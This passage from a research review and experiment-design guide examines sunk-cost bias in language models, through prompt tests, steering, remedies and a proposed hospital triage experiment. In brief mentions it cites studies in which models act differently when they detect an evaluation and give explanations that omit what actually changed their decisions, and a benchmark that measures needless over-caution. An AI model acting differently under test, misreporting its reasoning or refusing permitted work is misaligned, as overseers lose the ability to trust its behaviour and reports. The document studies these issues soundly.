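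| Copying textbook advice | None, or less willing to continue | Famous scenarios and prompts that name the fallacy |
| Playing an assigned character | Depends on the character | Prompts with a persona |
| Training that rewards pleasing answers | None, unless the user's wishes are plain | Prompts from users who hope to continue |
| Repeating what is already in the context | More of whatever the record contains | Agents with a long record of one approach |

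Several causes could operate at once, and the first two would partly cancel each other out. A model copying textbook advice could produce the near-zero effect that Bose found, but so could any model that read the prompts correctly, because the prompts made stopping the obvious answer. The executive persona led o4-mini to favour a declining division, which fits the third cause. The last cause could explain why agents persisted after dead ends in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*.

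Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, so it should have been a good test of the first cause, copying, but in the fishing game it gave up too early where people held on too long. Molinaro and colleagues note that it often failed to name an available option, so its early switching may be erratic play and is weak evidence about copying.

### Copying a bias from a description of it

A model might copy a bias from scientific papers that warn about it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* using loss aversion, the habit of giving losses more weight than equal gains. They did not test sunk costs, and they used only two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

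The models accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses. Each toss paid $6 on tails and lost money on heads, with the loss starting at $2 and rising over the series. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 weights losses between 6/5 and 6/4 times as heavily as gains, and Yechiam and Tarabeih used the midpoint, 1.35, as its score. A score of 1 means no loss aversion.

Before choosing, each model read either nothing or the abstract of one of three papers that pooled earlier studies of people. With no abstract, GPT-4o had a loss aversion score of 1.09. It scored 1.79 after reading a paper's abstract that put people's average at 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that found almost no loss aversion in people (1.07). A score of 1.79 roughly means rejecting a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4, even though the toss is worth $1 on average. Qwen moved in the same direction but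 much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full papers, it scored 1.52 and 1.08, respectively.

This result is weaker because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that has only a paper about how people gamble might reasonably answer as those people would. An earlier experiment in the same study avoided this problem. It described an invented experiment and then simply asked for the model's choices. Qwen scored 1.74 after reading that most people had avoided losses and about 0.94 after reading that most had accepted them. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

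In another test, models copied people's preferences less often when doing so lowered the expected winnings. The models read that people preferred one of two invented currencies of equal value. They followed that preference in 37.5% of runs when it didn't reduce the expected winnings, and in 17% when it halved them. If models copy sunk-cost behaviour in the same way, they should do it most when the options are close in value, but the prompt tests have mostly used decisions in which one option was clearly better.

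A similar experiment could separate the first two causes in the table. It would give some models Arkes and Blumer's paper before they decide whether to finish a half-built plane, and give others a paper that found no sunk-cost effect. The first group would be more willing to continue if models copy behaviour, and less willing if they copy advice. Until someone runs this experiment, a manager who pastes an article about escalation into the prompt as a safeguard can't be sure whether it will reduce the bias or strengthen it.

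### Which stage of training matters

Pretraining is a model's initial training to predict text, and fine-tuning is its later training on instructions and good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the two stages by swapping the fine-tuning data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They measured 32 biases, including the 30 that Malberg and colleagues collected, and repeated the training three times with different random settings.

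Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned gave the same result. Escalation of commitment was one of the 32 biases tested, but the conclusion concerns the overall pattern and might not hold for each bias separately.

Fine-tuning still had large effects. One test measures whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgment of an argument's logic. T5's score rose from −0.03 before its original fine-tuning to 0.50 after it, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Pretraining may therefore create a tendency that appears only after fine-tuning. The result also can't show whether models copy people's behaviour or their advice, because pretraining text contains plenty of both.

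Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the attention heads involved in a simple kind of sycophancy. Attention heads are small components of a model that carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B. Some cues were fake earlier answers presented as the model's own, which resembles a responsibility manipulation.

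In three of five models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the wrong answers. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they had without the cue, 69% to 92% of the changed answers returned to the correct option. Resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%. The same heads were largely responsible whether the cue was the user's opinion or the model's supposed earlier answer. Models may therefore stick to an earlier answer through much the same mechanism that makes them agree with a user, rather than through any drive to justify their earlier choice.

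Some evidence complicates the idea that models learn to follow cues because developers reward pleasing answers. Most of the models already followed cues after pretraining alone, when asked questions in plain text. Fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary examples without cues was enough to produce the same behaviour in chat. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its answers, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. But that stage rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, rather than answers that people like.

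The comparison began after an earlier stage that does train on preferred answers, so it can't measure how much that stage contributed. The heads also played only a modest role in sycophancy when models wrote free-form answers, the kind a founder asking about two years of work would get.

### Preferences and beliefs

*Behavioral Economics of AI* gives a reason to expect that such biases will not disappear just because models are newer. It covers tests of 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 questions from experiments on people, each asked 100 times. Six questions concern preferences, such as how much a loss hurts compared with a gain, and ten concern beliefs.

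Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On belief questions, however, larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper's tentative explanation is that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more rational.

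None of the questions was about sunk costs, which can affect advice through beliefs or preferences. The higher forecasts for the radar-blank plane were beliefs, whereas a dislike of waste is a preference. If the pattern carries over, a more advanced model would give the same forecast however much anyone had spent, but would be more reluctant to let the money go to waste. A researcher could test this by asking for the forecast and the recommendation separately.

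This prediction is uncertain because the models are old and because the reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* chose more rationally than the conversational ones.

### Reading and altering internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can average the activations over prompts that have some property, then subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The result is a direction, *v*. A probe uses a direction like this to guess from the activations alone whether a new prompt has the property. Steering changes the activations while the model generates its answer:

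*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Here *h* stands for the original activations and *α* for the strength of the change. If *v* represents a bias, subtracting it should reduce the bias.

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their first probes were almost perfect even at the earliest layer, because they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully that appeared only in the unbiased prompts. In a second version, the researchers put guidance in both prompts, telling the model in one that past examples are often a reliable guide to future performance and in the other that they are not. Neither piece of guidance mentioned past spending. The probes for judgment biases still averaged 99.8% accuracy, but because the two pieces of guidance differ in meaning, a probe could succeed by detecting which one the prompt contained, whether or not the model's answer was biased.

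Steering the models along a learned direction cut the rate of biased judgments by an average of 27.9%, but random directions worked about as well. At a strength of 1.5, the learned direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121 and random ones by 0.111. For Qwen, the reductions were 0.120 and 0.123. Disturbing the model in almost any way seems to reduce the score. This may be because a judgment counts as biased if the answer changes when the prompt includes the biasing information, so a model disrupted enough to give the same answer to everything would get a perfect score.

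The side effects were also larger than the headline figure. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability, but that was at a steering strength of 0.1, while the bias result used 2.6. Qwen, steered at 2.2, lost 19 points.

Like the study's combined judgment score, the probing and steering results include no separate figure for sunk costs.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, which is closer to sunk costs. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, which they might still win back, and less after a loss they have settled. An unfinished project resembles a paper loss, because stopping makes the loss final.

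Walsh and Barkett prompted models to choose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs after various gains and losses. The wording affected the wagers, but unlike people, the models bet more after larger settled losses. Walsh and Barkett then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled to find a direction in the model's activations. This direction also distinguished settled from unsettled outcomes in new prompts.

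Steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's wagers. Across 648 prompts, the median change was zero at every steering strength. Steering towards "paper" raised the average wager by about 12 francs, and steering towards "settled" raised it by 7 to 15 francs, although the two should have had opposite effects. Gemma's activations contained the information, but there was no sign that its choices depended on it. Likewise, detecting past spending in a model's activations with a probe would be poor evidence of a sunk-cost effect.

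The steering may also have been too weak to reveal an effect on the wager. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each outcome as settled or not, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%.

### How well the remedies work

Most users can't alter a model's activations, but anyone can change a prompt. None of the following tests measured a sunk-cost effect directly.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
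|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be a rational investor | 12 models, 16 questions | Rational answers up 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs |
| Add a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice | Three questions on risk | No further improvement |
| Add a summary of human biases and a warning to avoid them | The same three questions | Rational answers down about 29 points |
| Warn that this prompt contains a particular bias | Five models, three other biases | Average accuracy up in every model |
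| Tell the model to use only facts and expected outcomes | Three models, 30 judgment biases | Accuracy down 4.4 points |
| Steer the activations | Two models, judgment biases | Biased answers down 27.9%, but random changes did about as well |

The first three rows come from *Behavioral Economics of AI*, which attributes the summary's failure to information overload. Another possible explanation is that the models copied the errors the summary described. The four-step procedure also added a lot of text, but it didn't describe how people go wrong, and it didn't do the same damage. Similarly, GPT-4o became more loss-averse after reading about loss aversion.

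Naming the bias worked better in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, by Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues. They added misleading hints to yes-or-no questions, such as a claim that everyone else had given a certain answer. A second model wrote a warning about the bias in each prompt. Accuracy recovered, and for some models it rose above what it had been without a hint. The warnings helped least when the hint was the user's own opinion, which is how a founder's hopes would appear in a prompt.

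The design favors the warnings because the hint was always wrong. With only two possible answers, a model could always be right by rejecting the hint whenever it saw a warning. To find out whether the warnings improve judgment, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues would also have to attach them to correct hints.

Of these instructions, the one to use only facts and expected outcomes comes closest to asking the model to consider only future costs. Huang and colleagues list the five biases it helped most and the five it harmed most. Escalation is in neither list, so its accuracy changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points. For mental accounting, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 16.8%. However, the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the control prompt, so an instruction that changed the model's answers for good reasons could also lower the score.

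Another approach is to show the model several versions of a decision together. When Yechiam and Tarabeih asked GPT-4o about all the coin tosses at once, what it was told about people's choices affected its own only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying them did not lower the expected payoff. A user could similarly ask about the same project with nothing, $9m and $90m already spent, and request one rule for all three.

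An even simpler approach is to leave the amount already spent out of the prompt, so that it can't affect the model's advice. The user would still need to include anything learned from the spending, such as why earlier attempts failed, along with the cost to finish, the expected return and the value of stopping.

### Projects worth finishing

A remedy can reduce a sunk-cost effect by making a model recommend stopping more often, whatever the project. None of these studies checked for this. Suppose there are 200 projects like the owner's, each with $90m already spent. Half would return $15m if finished, so dropping one would cost $4m. The other half would return $6m, so finishing one would cost $5m.

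| | Good projects the model would finish | Bad projects the model would finish | Cost of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 5 × $4m + 15 × $5m = $95m |
| With a warning | 75 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 25 × $4m + 5 × $5m = $125m |

The warning prevents two-thirds of the recommendations to continue bad projects, but it makes the advice more expensive to follow overall. A test that used only bad projects would miss this added expense and count the warning as a success. A cap on total spending has the same weakness.

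A warning about sunk costs is riskier if the model had little bias to begin with. In Bose's scenarios, a warning could hardly have improved the answers. Chen and colleagues found that some models were less willing to continue after a mention of past spending, and a warning could make that error worse.

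## How to vary prior investment in an experiment

Whether a warning about sunk costs would improve a model's advice depends on how past spending affects the model when the options are almost equally good and when continuing is the better choice. Most published tests cover neither case. The illustrative experiment described here would cover both, but nobody has run it. In it, a hospital has software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The software has missed a safety target, and the hospital asks a model whether to continue towards deployment or stop.

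### Published tests of deployment decisions

No published test of a deployment or release decision seems to vary how much the organisation has already spent. The closest is SAFE, a benchmark introduced in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026). In one of its five settings, the model plays a clinical director who can deploy an emergency triage assistant at once or first inspect a validation report. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150 and cancelling earns nothing. Tafveez varied how likely the report was to reveal a problem, how serious the problem would be, the cost of inspection and how the prompt presented the evidence.

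Adding a sentence about past spending to SAFE would probably change few of the later decisions, because of another floor effect. When an inspection revealed a problem that the hospital could not fix before launch, o3 halted in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 94% and the two Claude models in 100%. A more sensitive test needs a safety problem that the hospital has a fair chance of fixing.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a scenario about a drug launch. The company's chief medical officer warns in writing that about 3% of patients may suffer a serious reaction, but the leadership decides to launch anyway. The model then receives an email request for a release authorisation that only it can send, and the score depends on whether it does. Adding the drug's development cost to the email would make this a rough sunk-cost test. However, every version would still contain an order from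 the leadership, which might influence the model strongly enough to hide any effect of the money.

### A sample prompt

The basic prompt for the triage experiment could read:

> A hospital has been testing software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The software recognised 96% of critical patients, short of the hospital's 98% safety target. The supplier drew each test hospital's non-refundable fee by lot, and this hospital paid $90m. Repairs and an independent retest would cost a further $6m, which the hospital can easily afford. There is a 50% chance that the software will then meet the target. If it does, the hospital will deploy it and gain $12m, after allowing for any remaining harm to patients. If it does not, the hospital will scrap it and gain nothing. Stopping today would bring in $2m. The hospital wants the higher expected return. Should it continue or stop? Answer with one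 word.

Two other versions replace $90m with $10m and $0, and change nothing else. Forward value is

*V* = *pB* − *C* − *R*

where *p* is the chance of success, *B* the payoff, *C* the remaining cost and *R* what stopping would bring. In this prompt *V* is 0.5 × $12m − $6m − $2m = −$2m, so the hospital should stop whatever it paid.

The hospital buys the software instead of building it so that the software, unlike the radar-blank plane, is equally close to completion in every version.

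The lottery is needed because models fill in background that the prompt leaves out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a product that costs $8 in one prompt and $5 in another. The researcher means to change only the price, but the model may assume that competitors' prices and the whole economy have changed too. Without the lottery, a model might take a $90m fee as a sign of better software or a richer hospital.

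Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, recommend telling the model what the experiment varies and over what range. That would remove the false inference but also reveal that the prompt is a test, and some models behave differently when the prompt reveals which experiment they are in. Setting the fee by lottery makes it uninformative without mentioning an experiment, but real suppliers don't set prices this way, so a second set of prompts should describe an ordinary contract. If past spending affects the advice only in that set, the model is probably inferring something about the software or the hospital from the fee.

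The figure of $90m might also influence the answer just by being large. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the total of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. Its average sentence was 6.3 months for a total of 2 and 6.8 months for a total of 12. To check for this effect, one more version should set the fee at $0 and mention that the supplier has annual sales of $90m.

### Cases on both sides of zero

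Raising the payoff from $4m to $28m in steps of $4m produces seven cases, with forward values from −$6m to +$6m. The hospital should stop in the first three, be indifferent in the fourth and continue in the last three. A model that always recommends stopping would look unbiased in the first three cases but give the wrong advice in the last three.

*ManagerBench* (2025) uses a similar safeguard. Its main scenarios make a model choose between a business goal and human safety. In its control scenarios, the benefit of pursuing the goal clearly outweighs the damage, so a model that gives up the goal is being too cautious. For the hospital, a researcher should likewise report separately how often the model continues when it should stop and how often it stops when it should continue, because the two kinds of error would cancel out in a single average.

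Some cases should change forward value by varying *p* or *C* while keeping the payoff, *B*, the same. Models in SAFE responded strongly to how serious a problem would be and weakly to how likely it was. Raising the severity from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%, whereas raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points. A model might similarly respond to a $4m change in the payoff but not to an equally valuable change in the chance of success.

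The hospital might instead ask whether to deploy the software without repairing or retesting it. That question can be answered only if the prompt gives the cost of both possible mistakes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a harmful event has a 30% chance of happening. Acting against it costs 20 if it was a false alarm, and failing to act costs 80 if it happens. Acting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14, and not acting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so acting is better.

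In a release decision, deploying an unsafe system is usually much worse than delaying a safe one. Under the rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a developer who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should deploy only if the odds that the system is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. To make the hospital's options nearly equally good, the prompts would have to vary the chance of danger around 1%. Models that barely respond to a rise from 10% to 70% are unlikely to respond to a rise from 0.5% to 2%, so the version with a retest is the better main experiment.

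### The effect of past spending in dollars

A logistic regression can separate the response to forward value from the response to past spending:

logit P(continue) = *a* + *bV* + *cS*

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so a 50% chance has a logit of 0 and a 73% chance has a logit of about 1. *V* is forward value in millions of dollars. *S* is 1 if the hospital has paid anything and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit the answers best.

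Suppose that *a* = 0, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4. The model would then continue at these rates:

| Payoff | Forward value | Nothing spent | Money spent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | −$6m | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.2 |
| $8m | −$4m | 11.9% | 16.8% | 4.9 |
| $12m | −$2m | 26.9% | 35.4% | 8.5 |
| $16m | $0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| $20m | +$2m | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 |
| $24m | +$4m | 88.1% | 91.7% | 3.6 |
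| $28m | +$6m | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 |

The same bias changes about one answer in ten when the options are equal and one in 65 when continuing is clearly right. If forward value were −$12m, it would change about one in 800, and an experiment that used only such cases would almost certainly fail to detect the bias.

Past spending raises the logit by *c*, and each extra $1m of forward value raises it by *b*. Past spending therefore has the same effect as $0.8m of forward value (*c*/*b* = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8). A hospital that has paid a fee and would lose $0.8m by continuing gets the same advice as one that has paid nothing and would break even. If *c* is negative, past spending makes the model advise quitting too readily, and the same division gives the size of that error.

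The dollar figure should always appear with *b*. If *b* were 0.05, the same *c* would give $8m, mainly because the model hardly responds to forward value.

The constant *a* captures any general lean towards continuing or stopping. A model with *a* = −1 and *b* = 0.5 is as likely to continue as to stop only when forward value reaches $2m, perhaps because its advice is risk-averse or cautious about medical software. This lean may produce poor advice, but it is not a sunk-cost effect because it is the same at every fee.

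The researcher can test whether the amount matters by replacing *cS* with separate terms for $10m and $90m. If people or models are reacting to waste, the larger fee should have the larger effect. If both fees have the same effect, they may be responding only to the fact that the hospital has paid.

A model that reasons before answering may just do the arithmetic. It would then stop in every case below zero and continue in every case above, and the regression could not produce a finite estimate of *b*. The case at exactly zero could also mislead, because a model with no reason to prefer either option might use the fee to break the tie every time. The fee would then make a difference of 100 points, even though the bias is worth almost nothing. Smaller steps around zero solve both problems. If the model always stops at −$0.1m and always continues at +$0.1m, whatever the fee, then past spending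 shifts its threshold for continuing by less than $0.2m.

In practice, people who ask for advice seldom state a payoff and a probability, so a second part of the experiment should replace these figures with a file of test reports, staff emails and supplier promises. Some files should be encouraging and others bleak, but only the fee should differ between versions of the same file. In separate runs, the researcher should ask the model only for the chance that the software will meet its target, to find out whether the fee affects the forecast.

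### Who decided, who answers and what they spent

Other features of the decision can change one at a time. Each matters here only if it changes the effect of past spending, which takes one more kind of term in the regression. Let *O* be 1 if the model itself chose the software and 0 if someone else did:

logit P(continue) = *a* + *bV* + *cS* + *dO* + *eSO*

The coefficient *d* measures a general attachment to one's own choice, whatever the fee, and *e* measures the extra effect of past spending when one made the choice oneself. With *b* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.2, past spending is worth 0.4/0.5 = $0.8m to a model that inherited the decision and (0.4 + 0.2)/0.5 = $1.2m to a model that made it.

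Merely telling a model that it made a decision is a weak test. In a stronger test, the researcher asks the model to choose between two software suppliers and give its reasons, and only then reveals the fee and the missed target. For comparison, the researcher copies the choice and reasons into a new session and attributes them to a previous adviser, so that both groups consider the same software and the same arguments for it. The two prompts should also apply the same job pressure, unlike those in the study by Barkett and colleagues.

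The experiment should test the effect of the model's role separately. In one version of the prompt, the hospital's purchasing system will carry out whatever the model answers. In another, the hospital's director asks for a recommendation and will make the decision. Long replies may give conditional advice or avoid the question, so a rater who can't see the fee should classify each reply as favouring continuing, favouring stopping or neither.

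Real directors who have paid $90m usually hope to continue, so the prompts must vary the director's hopes separately from the amount paid. A third of the advice prompts could say that the director hopes to continue, a third that the director hopes to stop, and a third could leave the director's hopes out. A regression can then estimate the effect of sycophancy separately from the effect of sunk costs.

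To vary the time invested, the experiment can replace the sentence about the fee with "Staff have spent 200,000 hours preparing for the software." At $50 an hour, that work is worth $10m, which matches the $10m version. Preparation can also give staff useful skills, which would be a good reason to continue, so the prompt should add that the remaining cost and the chance of success already take the staff's experience into account.

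Seven forward values, three fees, two decision-makers and two roles make 84 versions of the hospital scenario, without counting the director's hopes or staff time. That number is manageable for a model, since SAFE had 900 combinations and Tafveez ran each five times on every model. People can't answer 84 versions of the same question, so each person should see only one version of a scenario.

### Keeping the versions comparable

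Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's answers. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 had to identify a character's false belief about a box. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* the box instead of *in* it. The sample prompt therefore changes only one number. If a longer change is unavoidable, as with the sentence about staff time, both versions should be about the same length, because otherwise any difference in the answers might come from the extra text.

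The order of the answers can also affect which one a model chooses. In another task, Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between removing a small risk completely and achieving a larger overall reduction in harm. Jev chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses with the answers in one order and 65.6% with the order reversed. Half the hospital prompts should therefore end with "continue or stop" and half with "stop or continue".

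The scenarios should be invented, as in half of Bose's conditions, and should avoid the terms "sunk cost" and "escalation". Even "Fees are not refundable" might prompt a textbook answer from a model. That sentence could suppress a real effect, though it can't create a false one because it is in every version. Some prompts should therefore replace it with plainer wording, such as "The supplier keeps the fee."

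An experiment still needs these controls if it asks the model to explain its choice. Tafveez changed how prompts in SAFE presented the evidence, without adding information about the risk, for decisions that seemed likely to be sensitive to the change. Between 48% and 80% of these decisions flipped, but only 20% to 68% of the models' explanations mentioned the change. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a higher probability in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in 30% of cases. A model could similarly be influenced by the $90m without mentioning it, or mention it without being influenced.

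That experiment also suggests a drawback of using close decisions. Across SAFE, changing how the evidence was presented left the decision the same in 74% to 97% of matched cases, so presentation mattered most where the decision could go either way. The close decisions that best reveal a sunk-cost effect are therefore also likely to be the most sensitive to wording, and one wording of the hospital's question won't be enough.

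Trying many wordings tempts researchers to publish only the ones that worked. Lin recommends that researchers register their main comparison and analysis before collecting the answers, and disclose the prompts they abandoned. They should also record the exact model version and the date.

### Why 160 answers may count as four

Suppose a model answers the hospital prompt 160 times without past spending and 160 times with it. More repeats of the same prompt would tell us very little about other decisions, just as they would do little to reduce the uncertainty due to wording that Pagliaro measured. Lin uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating such answers as if each came from a different participant.

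The loss depends on how similar the answers to one prompt are, compared with answers to different prompts. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With *m* answers to each scenario and *n* answers altogether, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

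*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of cultural bias in models, found a correlation of 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. If the hospital experiment had the same correlation, 160 answers would be worth:

| Scenarios | Answers to each | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 20 | 26 |
| 40 | 4 | 88 |
| 160 | 1 | 160 |

Even a million answers to one scenario would be worth only 1/0.27 = 3.7 independent answers. These figures are a rough guide, since *ρ* might be quite different for a sunk-cost test. Giving the same scenario with and without the fee also helps, because any general leaning the model has in that scenario cancels out of the comparison. But the fee's effect can vary between scenarios, and only more scenarios can average that out. Bose acknowledges that each version in PsyAgentBench used one fixed scenario.

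The experiment therefore needs perhaps 40 or more scenarios, including the hospital. The others might involve a port's crane software or a school district's bus scheduler, each with its own payoffs and several wordings. Larger sets are feasible, since *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used 220 scenarios written by psychologists and collected 2.8 million answers to variations on them from 45 models.

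The regression should allow for differences between scenarios:

logit P(continue) = (*a* + *a*ᵢ) + *bV* + (*c* + *c*ᵢ)*S*

Here *a*ᵢ is how much more willing the model is to continue in scenario *i* than on average, and *c*ᵢ is how much the effect of past spending in that scenario differs from the average effect, *c*. Wordings can have their own terms. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats both items and wordings as random samples, so that the conclusion covers others the researcher might have used. It treats models as fixed because researchers pick them deliberately, so results from four models apply only to those four.

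A simpler method keeps the basic regression and adjusts its standard errors for clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the adjustment as a sliding scale. If the answers in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the standard errors stay the same. According to Lin, ignoring clusters can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

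Neither method makes up for having very few scenarios. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether presenting a request as an evaluation changes how models respond. Its pilot had 840 trials but only 20 items, and one of its main results had a p-value of exactly 0.050. The full study is to use 480 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions come in clusters.

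Even if a model never continues in 160 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to about 2.3%. A model that continued 2.3% of the time would still stop in all 160 runs about one time in 40 (0.977¹⁶⁰). At that rate, a service that gave such advice to 10,000 hospitals would tell about 230 of them to continue. The interval applies only to further runs of the same prompts, and the rate for a new scenario could be much higher.

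The hospital faces the same problem when it tests the software. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a developer who at first thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay. That developer needs at least 915 tests without a failure to justify deployment if the harm would occur once in 100 uses, and at least 9,204 if it would occur once in 1,000.

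### Measuring inheritance and amplification

To compare models with people, a researcher needs to give both the same items. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, did this for illusions about time, such as the feeling that an empty evening lasts longer than a busy one. They wrote pairs of short stories that differed in length by a median of two words, and gave them to 60 people and 14 models with the same instructions. Wherever people showed an illusion, the models erred in the same direction, but they chose the answer that the illusion predicts more often than people did, by an average of 17 percentage points.

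For sunk costs, the basic measure is how much past spending raises the share of answers that favour continuing, averaged over all the items. Call this *D*, with one value for unaided people, one for the model's own answers and one for people who decide after reading the model's advice. In an invented example:

| | Continue, nothing spent | Continue, money spent | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 42% | 54% | 12 points |
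| Model | 45% | 51% | 6 points |
| People advised by the model | 40% | 58% | 18 points |

The model inherits the bias if its *D* and that of unaided people are both reliably above zero. Here its *D* is 6 points and theirs is 12, so it inherits half of the human effect. It would amplify the bias in its own answers if its *D* were reliably larger than theirs, which it isn't. Amplification through advice is the *D* of advised people minus that of unaided people, here 18 − 12 = 6 points. Sycophancy could have this effect. A researcher who tested only the model would have missed the amplification and concluded that the model was less biased than people.

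Comparing people and models only on close decisions can be misleading, because models are often more consistent. Suppose people have *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, and a model has *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. When forward value is zero, past spending raises the share who continue by 12 points among people and 23 points for the model, so the model seems to amplify the bias. But past spending has the same effect as $2.5m of forward value for people, and $0.5m for the model. Averaging over the seven cases from −$6m to +$6m also shows a larger effect for people, about 11 points compared with 4 for the model. Researchers should therefore measure *D* over evenly spaced cases and report the dollar equivalents beside it.

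Measuring amplification through advice takes many participants, randomly assigned to four groups that combine advice or no advice with past spending or none. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases Analysis Report* (2025) used this design for its hotel room scenario. If each person gives one answer, an 80% chance of detecting amplification of 6 points requires about 2,200 people per group, or 8,700 altogether. The same chance of detecting a change of 13 points, which the hotel trial found, requires only about 460 per group, and that trial had roughly 470. Asking each person about several scenarios would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than the number of extra answers suggests, because one person's answers are not independent of one another.
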